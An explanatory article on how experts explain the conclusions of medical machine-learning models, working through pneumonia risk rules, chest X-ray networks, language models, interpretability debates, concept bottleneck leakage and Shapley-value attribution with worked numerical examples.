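# How an expert explains a medical AI model's conclusion from its computations

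## How a medical model gets from patient data to a conclusion

A medical machine-learning model is a computer program that turns data about a patient into a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a triage level. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation but not the numbers in it, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known answers in a large set of past cases.

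To explain one of these conclusions, an expert has to state what the model took in, what operations it performed and why its conclusion follows from them. How hard that is depends largely on the kind of model. For example, three very different models could all arrive at "pneumonia" for the same invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who comes to a clinic with a cough and shortness of breath. Her temperature is 38.6 °C and her pulse is 112. The doctor hears crackles over her right lung, but her breath sounds are of normal strength. She has never had asthma.

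### A weighted sum of findings

The simplest medical models give each finding a fixed weight and add up the weights. Heckerling and colleagues published a rule of this type in 1990, and a later Dutch study of such rules, *Can history and exam alone reliably predict pneumonia?*, lists the rule's weights. The rule takes in five pieces of data, called input variables. Each is a yes-or-no finding that enters the sum as 1 or 0.

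| Finding | Weight | This patient | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting value | | | −1.705 |
| Temperature above 37.7 °C | 0.494 | yes | 0.494 |
| Pulse above 100 | 0.428 | yes | 0.428 |
| Crackles | 0.658 | yes | 0.658 |
| Decreased breath sounds | 0.638 | no | 0 |
| No asthma | 0.691 | yes | 0.691 |
| Total | | | 0.566 |

A standard formula, the sigmoid, then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

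probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

For this patient the result is 0.64, or 64 percent. To turn this number into a conclusion, someone has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, the output is "pneumonia", because 64 percent is above it.

The 64 percent figure may be too high. Van Vugt, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of serum C reactive protein and procalcitonin concentrations*, studied 2,820 adults with acute cough in 12 European countries, of whom 5 percent had pneumonia on an X-ray. They fitted a weighted sum and also made a rough version in which every finding counts one point. Ebell (2019), in *Identifying Outpatients with Acute Cough at Very Low Risk of Pneumonia*, lists the points. The patient scores at least four, for crackles, breathlessness, fast pulse and fever, and a score of three or more is high risk. Of the 346 people in the high-risk group, 63 (18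 percent) had pneumonia.

The same woman's estimated risks under two published rules differ by a factor of more than three. Schierenberg, Minnaard and colleagues (2016), in *External Validation of Prediction Models for Pneumonia in Primary Care Patients*, tested six such rules on patients from eight studies. Predicted and observed rates of pneumonia agreed closely for the van Vugt model, but not for Heckerling's. An expert can therefore correctly describe how a model reached 64 percent even if that figure is wrong.

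Three measures of performance recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both change with the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Heckerling's rule had an AUROC of 0.82 in the patients used to develop it and 0.72 across the later data that Schierenberg and colleagues pooled.

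### An image network

Suppose the clinic now takes a chest X-ray and passes it to a neural network, a model that puts its input through many successive layers of arithmetic. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained an early and well-known example, the 121-layer network in *CheXNet*, to detect pneumonia. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, so the input variables are 50,176 brightness values, one for each pixel. The network receives no information about crackles, fever or asthma.

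Most of the layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds the products. The sums form a new map, which the next layer processes in the same way. Each number the network computes along the way is called an activation. Early maps tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and later maps to larger and more complicated patterns.

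At the end, the network reduces each of its last maps to one number, takes a weighted sum of these numbers and applies the sigmoid. This step has the same form as Heckerling's rule, but the terms in Heckerling's rule have names any doctor knows, while the terms in the network's sum are whatever patterns training produced.

The output is a number between 0 and 1 that Rajpurkar and colleagues describe as the probability of pneumonia. Two features of the training complicate that description. The labels came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so the network learned to predict what a report would mention. The training also gave pneumonia images extra weight in proportion to their scarcity. Under this weighting, an ideally trained network would output 0.5 for an image that is as likely as the average training image to carry the pneumonia label.

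A number like this needs a threshold even more than the weighted sum did, and the choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) tried several thresholds on one system for reading chest X-rays in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*. The figures below are for consolidation in outpatients. Consolidation is the filling of air spaces in the lung, and it is the usual sign of pneumonia on an X-ray.

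| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of outpatient X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (developer's default) | 53.2% | 86.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.090 | 80.9% | 68.0% | 40.3% |
| 0.044 | 97.9% | 29.4% | 69.9% |

If the patient's X-ray scored 0.12, the system would raise an alert at a threshold of 0.090 but not at the default threshold, even though the network's computations would be identical. Whether the system reports pneumonia therefore depends partly on the threshold someone chose, which is not part of the network.

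There is no standard way to set the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes setting a threshold for one group of experimental classifiers so that 80 percent of the positive images in a validation set score above it. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a product with a fixed threshold of 0.50 on 940 patients. At that threshold, the product detected consolidation with 77 percent sensitivity and 82 percent specificity. It returned a yes or no for each finding and drew a box around the suspicious area. The researchers had no access to the underlying scores, so they could not tell whether a yes was just above the threshold or far above it.

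### A language model

The doctor might instead type the case into a language model: "58-year-old woman, cough and breathlessness, temperature 38.6, pulse 112, crackles on the right, no history of asthma. The most likely diagnosis is". *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) lists diagnosis, summarizing notes and answering questions about health records among the medical uses of such models. Some of these models had extra training on medical text, and others are general-purpose.

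The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that these lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them without erasing what was already there. The layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from "no" to "asthma" in "no history of asthma". Heckerling's rule doesn't need this step because it has a box to tick for asthma. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately, and Sawant and Krejčí single it out as especially hard to interpret.

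After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next piece of text. The software either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, favoring higher-scoring tokens. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. The model's conclusion, such as "pneumonia", is text generated this way. Many current models first generate a long stretch of written reasoning by the same process.

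A model that writes its conclusion as text ordinarily has no threshold for a disease. It writes "pneumonia" when that word scores higher than the other possible continuations, such as "bronchitis". A hospital that wanted an alert could add a threshold by asking the model a yes-or-no question and setting a cut-off on the score for "yes".

### Why a full record of the arithmetic explains so little

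In principle, anyone who has a network's weights can rerun it on the patient's data and record every calculation exactly. For Heckerling's rule, that record is the table above, which a doctor can check in a minute.

A full list of a network's calculations is useless as an explanation, first of all because of its size. Moving a single three-by-three grid of weights over every position of a 224-by-224 image takes about 450,000 multiplications, and an image network contains many such grids. Language models have billions of weights. In the standard design, each weight is used in at least one multiplication per token, so a case description of a hundred tokens requires hundreds of billions of multiplications.

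A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is one number. These numbers usually don't stand for things a person could name. If they did, size would matter less, because an expert could skip the multiplications and report that the "crackles" neuron was high and the "asthma" neuron low. Sawant and Krejčí explain that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores a concept as a pattern spread over many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns. Researchers call this superposition, and they call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

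Suppose a model represents "fever" when neuron A is at 0.8 and neuron B is at 0.6, and "rental contract" when A is at 0.6 and B is at −0.8. Someone who sees only that A is active cannot tell whether the text is about a sick patient or a flat. Checking B as well distinguishes the two patterns, but a real model has thousands of neurons in a layer, more concepts than neurons, and no list of which patterns mean what. Some neurons respond to only one thing, and they can be in the same layer as polysemantic ones. One attempt to recover the missing list of patterns uses sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a few active patterns at a time.

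### Reading the rule, or explaining it afterwards

If a model is simple enough, an expert can explain its conclusion directly from its rule. Without the crackles, the patient's total would fall from 0.566 to −0.092 and her probability from 64 to 48 percent, just under the 50 percent threshold. The expert can therefore say, "Given her other findings, the crackles tipped it," and anyone can verify this claim about the model by redoing the sum.

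For complex models, experts mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues made heatmaps for their X-ray network by taking its last set of maps, multiplying each by its weight for the disease, adding them together and stretching the result over the X-ray. They report that in one patient with pneumonia in two parts of the lungs, the network picked out both. Such a heatmap shows a location, but not what about the tissue there raised the score or which operations raised it.

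Researchers use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) found that some treat them as synonyms, while others use "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly and "explainable" for post-hoc methods. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. For example, researchers had treated a model's attention weights as a built-in explanation of its output, but later work cast doubt on that.

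### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations, which matters whenever an expert explains a model's conclusion to a doctor or a patient. An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the reader. For Heckerling's rule, "The model predicted pneumonia partly because she has no asthma" is faithful, though it sounds odd, because the absence of asthma added 0.691, the largest single term in her sum. "The model predicted pneumonia because she is coughing and short of breath" sounds more plausible, but it is false because the rule has no term for either symptom.

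A reader can check an explanation of a five-weight model against the weights and would soon notice if it were false. With a network, the reader has nothing to compare the explanation against, so can't tell a convincing false explanation from a true one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation, because people can only rate how plausible it is. If a panel of radiologists approves of a heatmap, this shows only that the heatmap agrees with the radiologists' judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the user acts on reasoning the model never used.

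Language models make this problem worse because they can produce fluent medical explanations on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that a common stage of their training, which rewards answers people prefer, may make their explanations less faithful. This is a hypothesis, and the paper notes that the field had no agreed measure of faithfulness to settle such questions. The field still lacks one, and researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis.

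## What a complete account contains, shown on a model that can be read

A complete account of a conclusion gives the inputs, the operations in order and the reason. These three parts are easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. Here is a fictional one that estimates the chance that a patient with pneumonia will die:

log-odds = −5.0 + 0.03 × age + 0.9 if confused + 0.6 if blood pressure is low − 0.5 if asthmatic

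The log-odds is the total that the sigmoid turns into a probability, as in Heckerling's rule. A total of 0 means a risk of 50 percent, and lower totals mean lower risks. Suppose a hospital admits patients whose risk is at least 10 percent and treats the others at home. A confused asthmatic aged 70 with normal blood pressure scores −5.0 + 2.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = −2.5. Her risk is 7.6 percent, so the conclusion is "treat at home".

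### A test for each part

To test an account, its author can give it to a second expert who has no access to the model and ask what the model would output for a changed patient. If the account is complete, the second expert should get these answers:

| Change to the patient | Log-odds | Risk | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 7.6% | treat at home |
| No asthma | −2.0 | 11.9% | admit |
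| Low blood pressure | −1.9 | 13.0% | admit |
| Aged 85 | −2.05 | 11.4% | admit |
| Not confused | −3.4 | 3.2% | treat at home |
| Also has diabetes | −2.5 | 7.6% | treat at home |

The diabetes row tests the list of inputs. Diabetes matters in medicine, but this model does not use it as an input, so the output stays the same. The list must also state how each input is coded, such as the cut-off for "low" blood pressure. The coding in real medical data can be harder to guess. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a data set of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which 91 percent had a heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. A second expert who knew only that "heart rate" was an input would enter 80 for a healthy patient, a value absent from the training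 data.

The rows for age and blood pressure test whether an account includes the model's operations. The statement "Age, confusion and low blood pressure raise the risk, and asthma lowers it" is true of the model but gives only the direction of each change. To tell whether the 85-year-old's risk crosses 10 percent, the second expert needs an account that includes the weights, the sigmoid and the threshold.

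The reason is harder to identify, because a list of operations doesn't show which terms matter most. A useful reason compares the conclusion with the one the patient nearly got. For this patient, the expert could say, "The model puts her below 10 percent because she has asthma. Without asthma, it would put her at 11.9 percent and the hospital would admit her." Someone who understands this reason can also find other changes that would reverse the conclusion, such as low blood pressure or being 81 or older.

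*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a similar test on people, a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and how the formula behaves as one variable changes. There was no standard protocol for such measurements. With medical models, the second expert might also answer from medical knowledge and ignore the account. Any doctor would guess, for example, that confusion raises the risk of death. The asthma row is a better test, because a doctor who guessed would probably get the direction wrong.

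### An exact account of a misleading weight

Every number in the account above is correct, but asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. The weight of −0.5 shows how the model treats asthma and should not be read as a fact about the disease. Real models have made the same error as this one. The best-known example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues describe.

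The project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum used in the fictional model. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

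The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In slides, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent home asthmatics, whose low risk depended on being admitted. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that this use would invalidate the model, since asthmatics would receive less aggressive treatment than the asthmatics in its training data did.

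The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from the networks, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

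Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Asthma lowered the predicted risk again, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these effects too. According to the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network had probably learned those patterns without anyone noticing. Reading a simple model can therefore reveal problems in the data, but a more complex model trained on the same data may have learned misleading patterns that the simple one missed.

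Repairing the model also requires a judgment that cannot be made from the data. In the fictional model, setting the asthma weight to 0 gives the patient a risk of 11.9 percent, and setting it to +0.5 gives 18.2 percent. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records received intensive care, the records cannot show which figure is closer to her risk without it. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get.

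### Curves in place of weights

The newer model was a generalized additive model. It replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Here b is a fixed starting value, and each f is a function of one input, fitted to the data during training. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. To read the model, an expert finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of each function's graph, reads off the height of the curve and adds up the heights.

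In the fictional model, every year of age adds 0.03. The age curve that Caruana and colleagues found stays flat at about −0.27 until age 50, reaches zero at about 70, climbs to +0.35 by 86 and then levels off. Because they shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, a height of +0.35 means that age adds more to this patient's risk than to the average patient's. The 2.1 points for age in the fictional model are instead relative to a newborn.

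Some inputs matter in combination, so the researchers also added functions of two inputs, which they displayed as colored grids. In the grid for age and cancer, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs.

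The additive model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, so the additive model closed most of that gap while remaining readable. Results like this are one reason some researchers, such as Cynthia Rudin, want only readable models to be used for high-stakes decisions.

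An expert can also use the curves to say exactly how much a patient's age added to their score without knowing why. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The paper suggests that retirement may change people's insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artifact of the model.

### Who the expert is

Reading the asthma weight takes only arithmetic, but recognizing it as dangerous takes some knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics. The model's inputs did not include treatment, so nobody could have found the cause of the pattern in the model. Few people know both the model and the disease well. In *What is Interpretability?*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) note that an explanation an engineer understands may mean nothing to a radiologist.

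Explaining a model's conclusion therefore often takes at least two people. An engineer can state the inputs and operations, and a clinician can judge whether the reason makes medical sense. If the clinician can't use the engineer's account to predict the model's output when a patient's details change, the account fails the prediction test and the clinician can't yet work with it.

In June 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), a US physicians' organization, set a standard for such explanations, described in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025). A device counts as explainable only if its explanation of how it reached its output is "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human". The AMA wants independent third parties, such as regulators or medical specialty societies, to decide whether a device meets this standard, rather than relying on the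 developer's word. It also wants clinical care to use explainable tools with safety and efficacy data, except in rare, justified cases. It says an explanation does not replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials.

It is not entirely clear who counts as a qualified human. The AMA resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints an existing AMA policy that defines the term as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. But the AMA's press release on the 2025 standard refers to "physicians, and other qualified humans". Under the policy's narrower definition, an engineer who knew every weight in the model would not qualify.

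The standard emphasizes the reader, but an explanation can be useful to a physician without being faithful to the model's computation. The terms that Robeznieks lists include no method for checking an explanation against the computation, so a third party would have to add one, such as the prediction test. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, quotes a report to the AMA's 2026 meeting that still lists "opaque model reasoning" among the significant challenges.

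### Turning a full account into a usable one

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable. Their main example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments 77 percent of the time. An engineer could list the input values, all the weights and the rule for choosing a category, and deduce the output from them. They consider this list an explanation however long it gets, because an explanation that is too complex to understand easily is still an explanation.

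They are partly right by the prediction test. A second expert with a computer could use the list to work out the output for any changed mammogram. But the list contains no reason a person could grasp, so it lacks the third part of a complete account. Erasmus and colleagues call the missing step interpretation, which means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways, and each affects what a doctor may conclude.

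A partial interpretation changes the explanation but keeps the statement being explained. For instance, an engineer might replace a very long derivation of the output "dense" with a shorter one. A total interpretation changes that statement too. Suppose the engineer's account mentions a variable *v* that affects the density category, and further study shows that *v* stands for white tissue on the mammogram. The engineer can then write "white tissue" for *v* everywhere, including in the statement being explained. The new account is much easier to understand, but it is accurate only to the extent that *v* matches white tissue. If *v* also responds to the settings of the X-ray machine, for example, the new account describes something other than the model.

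An account is local relative to another if it explains only some of the outputs the other explains. "Without asthma, her risk would be 11.9 percent instead of 7.6" is local because it holds for this patient. Asthma lowers her risk by about four points, but for a 30-year-old who is not confused and has normal blood pressure, it lowers the risk only from 1.6 to 1.0 percent. A doctor who assumed a four-point drop for the younger patient would be badly wrong. "Asthma multiplies the odds of death by 0.61" is global because it holds for every patient the model scores. For the breast-density network, a map of the pixels that most affected one mammogram's category would be local.

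An interpretation can be isomorphic or approximative. An isomorphic interpretation describes the same computation in another form. For example, the fictional model could be rewritten, with no loss except rounding, so that confusion multiplies the odds by 2.5, low blood pressure by 1.8, asthma by 0.61 and each year of age by 1.03. An approximative interpretation describes a simpler model with similar outputs, such as one that gives one point each for confusion, low blood pressure and age over 75. Because this version leaves out asthma, a second expert who relied on it would wrongly predict that removing the patient's asthma would not change the model's output.

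Engineers can approximate a network like the breast-density model by training a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to copy its outputs. Erasmus and colleagues report that these trees tend to become very large for useful networks. A smaller tree is easier to read but copies the network less accurately.

### Where reading breaks down

The fictional model is readable, unlike other models of the same mathematical form, because it has only four inputs, all with plain names. Lipton distinguishes three senses of "transparent" and argues that weighted sums do not automatically meet all three.

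A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. This is easy with four inputs but impractical with thousands, and Lipton concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large weighted sum. Decision trees fall in between because a triage tree might have thousands of branches, while any one patient passes through only a dozen. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models using Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

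Caruana and colleagues ran into the problem of size with a second additive model, which predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms. Nobody can study that many graphs, so the authors sorted the terms for each patient and showed the six that raised the risk most. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93 percent, they were:

| Input | Value | Added to the log-odds |
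|---|---|---|
| Inpatient visits ever | 40 | 0.314 |
| Inpatient visits, last 12 months | 19 | 0.302 |
| Inpatient visits, last 6 months | 10 | 0.278 |
| Inpatient visits, last 3 months | 4 | 0.214 |
| Amoxicillin (an antibiotic) | large doses | 0.199 |
| Verapamil (a heart and blood-pressure drug) | large doses | 0.187 |

The list fails the prediction test, although it sounds convincing. Its six terms add up to 1.49, which would raise the patient's risk from the average readmission rate of 8.9 percent to about 30 percent. The rest of the increase, to 93 percent, comes from terms that are not on the list. The authors acknowledge that six terms are not a full explanation, and say that the number relevant to one patient is often below 100. But a doctor could not keep even several dozen terms in mind as a reason.

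The first four rows also overlap, because a visit last month counts in all of them. A patient with fewer visits in the last three months would also have fewer in every longer period, unless they had made more visits earlier. An expert can calculate exactly how changing only one input would affect the model's output, but the changed inputs may describe a patient who could hardly exist.

Overlap between inputs also undermines decomposability, Lipton's second meaning, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A weight can look intuitive and still depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

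Suppose, for example, that vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20 to 10 percent in old people and from 4 to 2 percent in young people. In a group of 1,000 old people, 800 are vaccinated, and in a group of 1,000 young people, 200 are. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 84 get flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people. A model whose only input is vaccination will give it a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. If age is added as an input, the weight for vaccination becomes negative. An expert could describe either model's operations without error. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their curves would also change if they added or removed an input and retrained the model.

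Lipton's third meaning, algorithmic transparency, is about training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. If a hospital refits such a model every year and the asthma weight changes, the change must come from the data or the set-up, not from chance in training. Deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the term differently, for models whose path from input to output is open to inspection.

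### Named concepts inside a network

None of these readable models can do much with an X-ray, because a weight on a single pixel has no medical meaning. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to combine a network's ability to process images with inputs that a doctor would recognize. One layer of their network had one number for each of ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They trained these numbers to match radiologists' grades, and the later layers computed the conclusion from the ten numbers alone.

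The study used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The concept models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, about the same as an ordinary network's 0.44. On a second task, identifying bird species, they were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary network.

The design lets a radiologist correct the model. If the number for bone spurs is high because of a flaw in the image, the radiologist can replace it and see how the conclusion changes. When the researchers replaced two of the ten numbers with the true grades, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The same procedure yields statements such as "If the model had graded the joint space as normal, it would not have predicted severe arthritis." These statements apply only to the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might go along with arthritis without causing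 it. Lowering the model's number for swelling could then lower its prediction, even though reducing the swelling in the knee would not change the arthritis.

Even at its best, such a model supports only part of a complete account. An 18-layer network computes the ten numbers from the pixels, and it is no easier to read than any other image network. In the knee model, a second network, with three layers, turns the concepts into a severity grade, so that step is not a simple sum.

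A more serious problem is that the numbers may contain more information than their names suggest. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept instead of ten. One concept provides fairly little information about overall severity, so these models should have done poorly. For comparison, they also predicted severity from the radiologists' true grade for the same concept.

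| How the model was trained | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Concepts first, then severity from the predicted concepts | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Each step separately, severity from the true grades | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True grades, no image | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When the researchers trained both steps together, the model predicted severity from a single concept almost as well as from all ten, and much better than the true grade of that concept would allow. The model's number for that concept must therefore have carried other information about the knee. This is possible because the number is a decimal, while the radiologist's grade is one of a few fixed levels. Values of 1.2 and 1.4 both look like a grade of 1, but the network can use the difference to pass on how severe the arthritis is overall. Researchers call this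 leakage. The explanation "The model found a narrow joint space and therefore predicted severe arthritis" would then sound plausible but leave out much of what determined the prediction. The other two ways of training gave errors close to the yardstick. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that training each step separately may be the only way to get a model that works as intended.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage can occur even when the concept numbers match the radiologists' grades. One warning sign is accuracy higher than the true concepts alone would allow, which is how *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage. The paper adds that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand may make its conclusions worse. Koh and colleagues had already seen this in a model trained with little weight on the concepts. Its error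 rose slightly when they put in the true values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before the next step so that the decimals can't carry extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a cat might get the labels of a truck, and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. On standard sets of everyday photographs, an older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly, while the new design showed no sign of leakage.

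However, a low leakage score does not show that a model bases its conclusion on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored leakage by how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. Three of the four designs tested scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. An expert who explained that model's conclusion by its concepts would be citing numbers the model did not use to reach it.

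## Scoring how much each input contributed

When a model is too complex to read, an expert can still run it on altered versions of a patient's data and see how the output changes. Attribution methods turn these comparisons into scores. Each score measures how much one input variable contributed to one output, relative to a reference input called the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, such as the baseline, that users rarely see.

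### Shapley values

Suppose two invented models estimate the risk of meningitis from two findings, fever and a stiff neck:

| Findings | Combination model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fever only | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Stiff neck only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For a patient with both fever and a stiff neck, the combination model gives a risk of 0.85, which is 0.80 higher than with neither. Fever's share of that 0.80 depends on which finding is added first. Adding fever first raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. Adding it after the stiff neck raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.85, a gain of 0.60. The Shapley value is the average gain over all possible orders, so fever scores (0.10 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.35. The stiff neck scores (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45, and the two scores add up to 0.80.

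Lloyd Shapley devised this average in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with d inputs, the score of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

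Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of ways to compute Shapley values for machine-learning models. They argued for Shapley values on the grounds that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference in output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

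In the additive model, fever adds 0.35 to the risk and a stiff neck adds 0.45, whichever comes first, so the scores are the same as for the combination model. But if the patient's fever went away, her risk would fall to 0.25 in the combination model and only to 0.50 in the additive one. The scores don't show this difference, which arises because the combination model responds mostly to the two findings together, while the additive model counts each one separately.

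Scoring pairs of inputs shows the difference between the combination model and the additive model. The Shapley-Taylor index, one method that Sarpong and Commey describe, gives the combination model 0.10 for fever, 0.20 for a stiff neck and 0.50 for having both. It gives the additive model 0.35, 0.45 and 0. However, a model with 46 inputs, like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, has 1,035 pairs to score.

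Even ordinary Shapley values take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with every added input. Forty-six inputs form about 70 trillion sets. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the scores from the outputs. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for decision trees and combinations of them.

### What it means to remove a lab value

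The formula requires the model's output with some inputs removed, but most models cannot run with missing values, so each removed value has to be replaced with another. The obvious replacement for a yes-or-no finding is "no", but a lab value has several possible replacements, and the choice affects what the score measures.

Zero is an easy baseline to program, but it is usually wrong for medicine. No living patient has a potassium level of zero, and in some records zero has a special meaning, as with the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data. A normal value, such as the middle of the healthy range, makes more sense to a doctor because the score then measures the effect of the abnormality. But someone has to decide what is normal for different patients, such as pregnant women or children.

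A third option is to fill the gap with values from other patients and average the model's outputs. The user then has to choose which patients. Hemoglobin and hematocrit, for example, are two measures of anemia that nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.50 if hemoglobin is low and 0.10 if it is normal, and ignores hematocrit. A quarter of patients have low values of both, and the rest have normal values of both, so the average risk is 0.20. For a patient with low values, the Shapley scores are:

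| Source of the replacement values | Hemoglobin | Hematocrit |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only patients who match this one on the values kept | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the replacement values come from any patient (the interventional choice), hematocrit scores zero because changing it never changes the output. If they come only from matching patients (the conditional choice), a low hematocrit implies a low hemoglobin, so either value alone is enough to raise the expected risk to 0.50, and the two share the credit.

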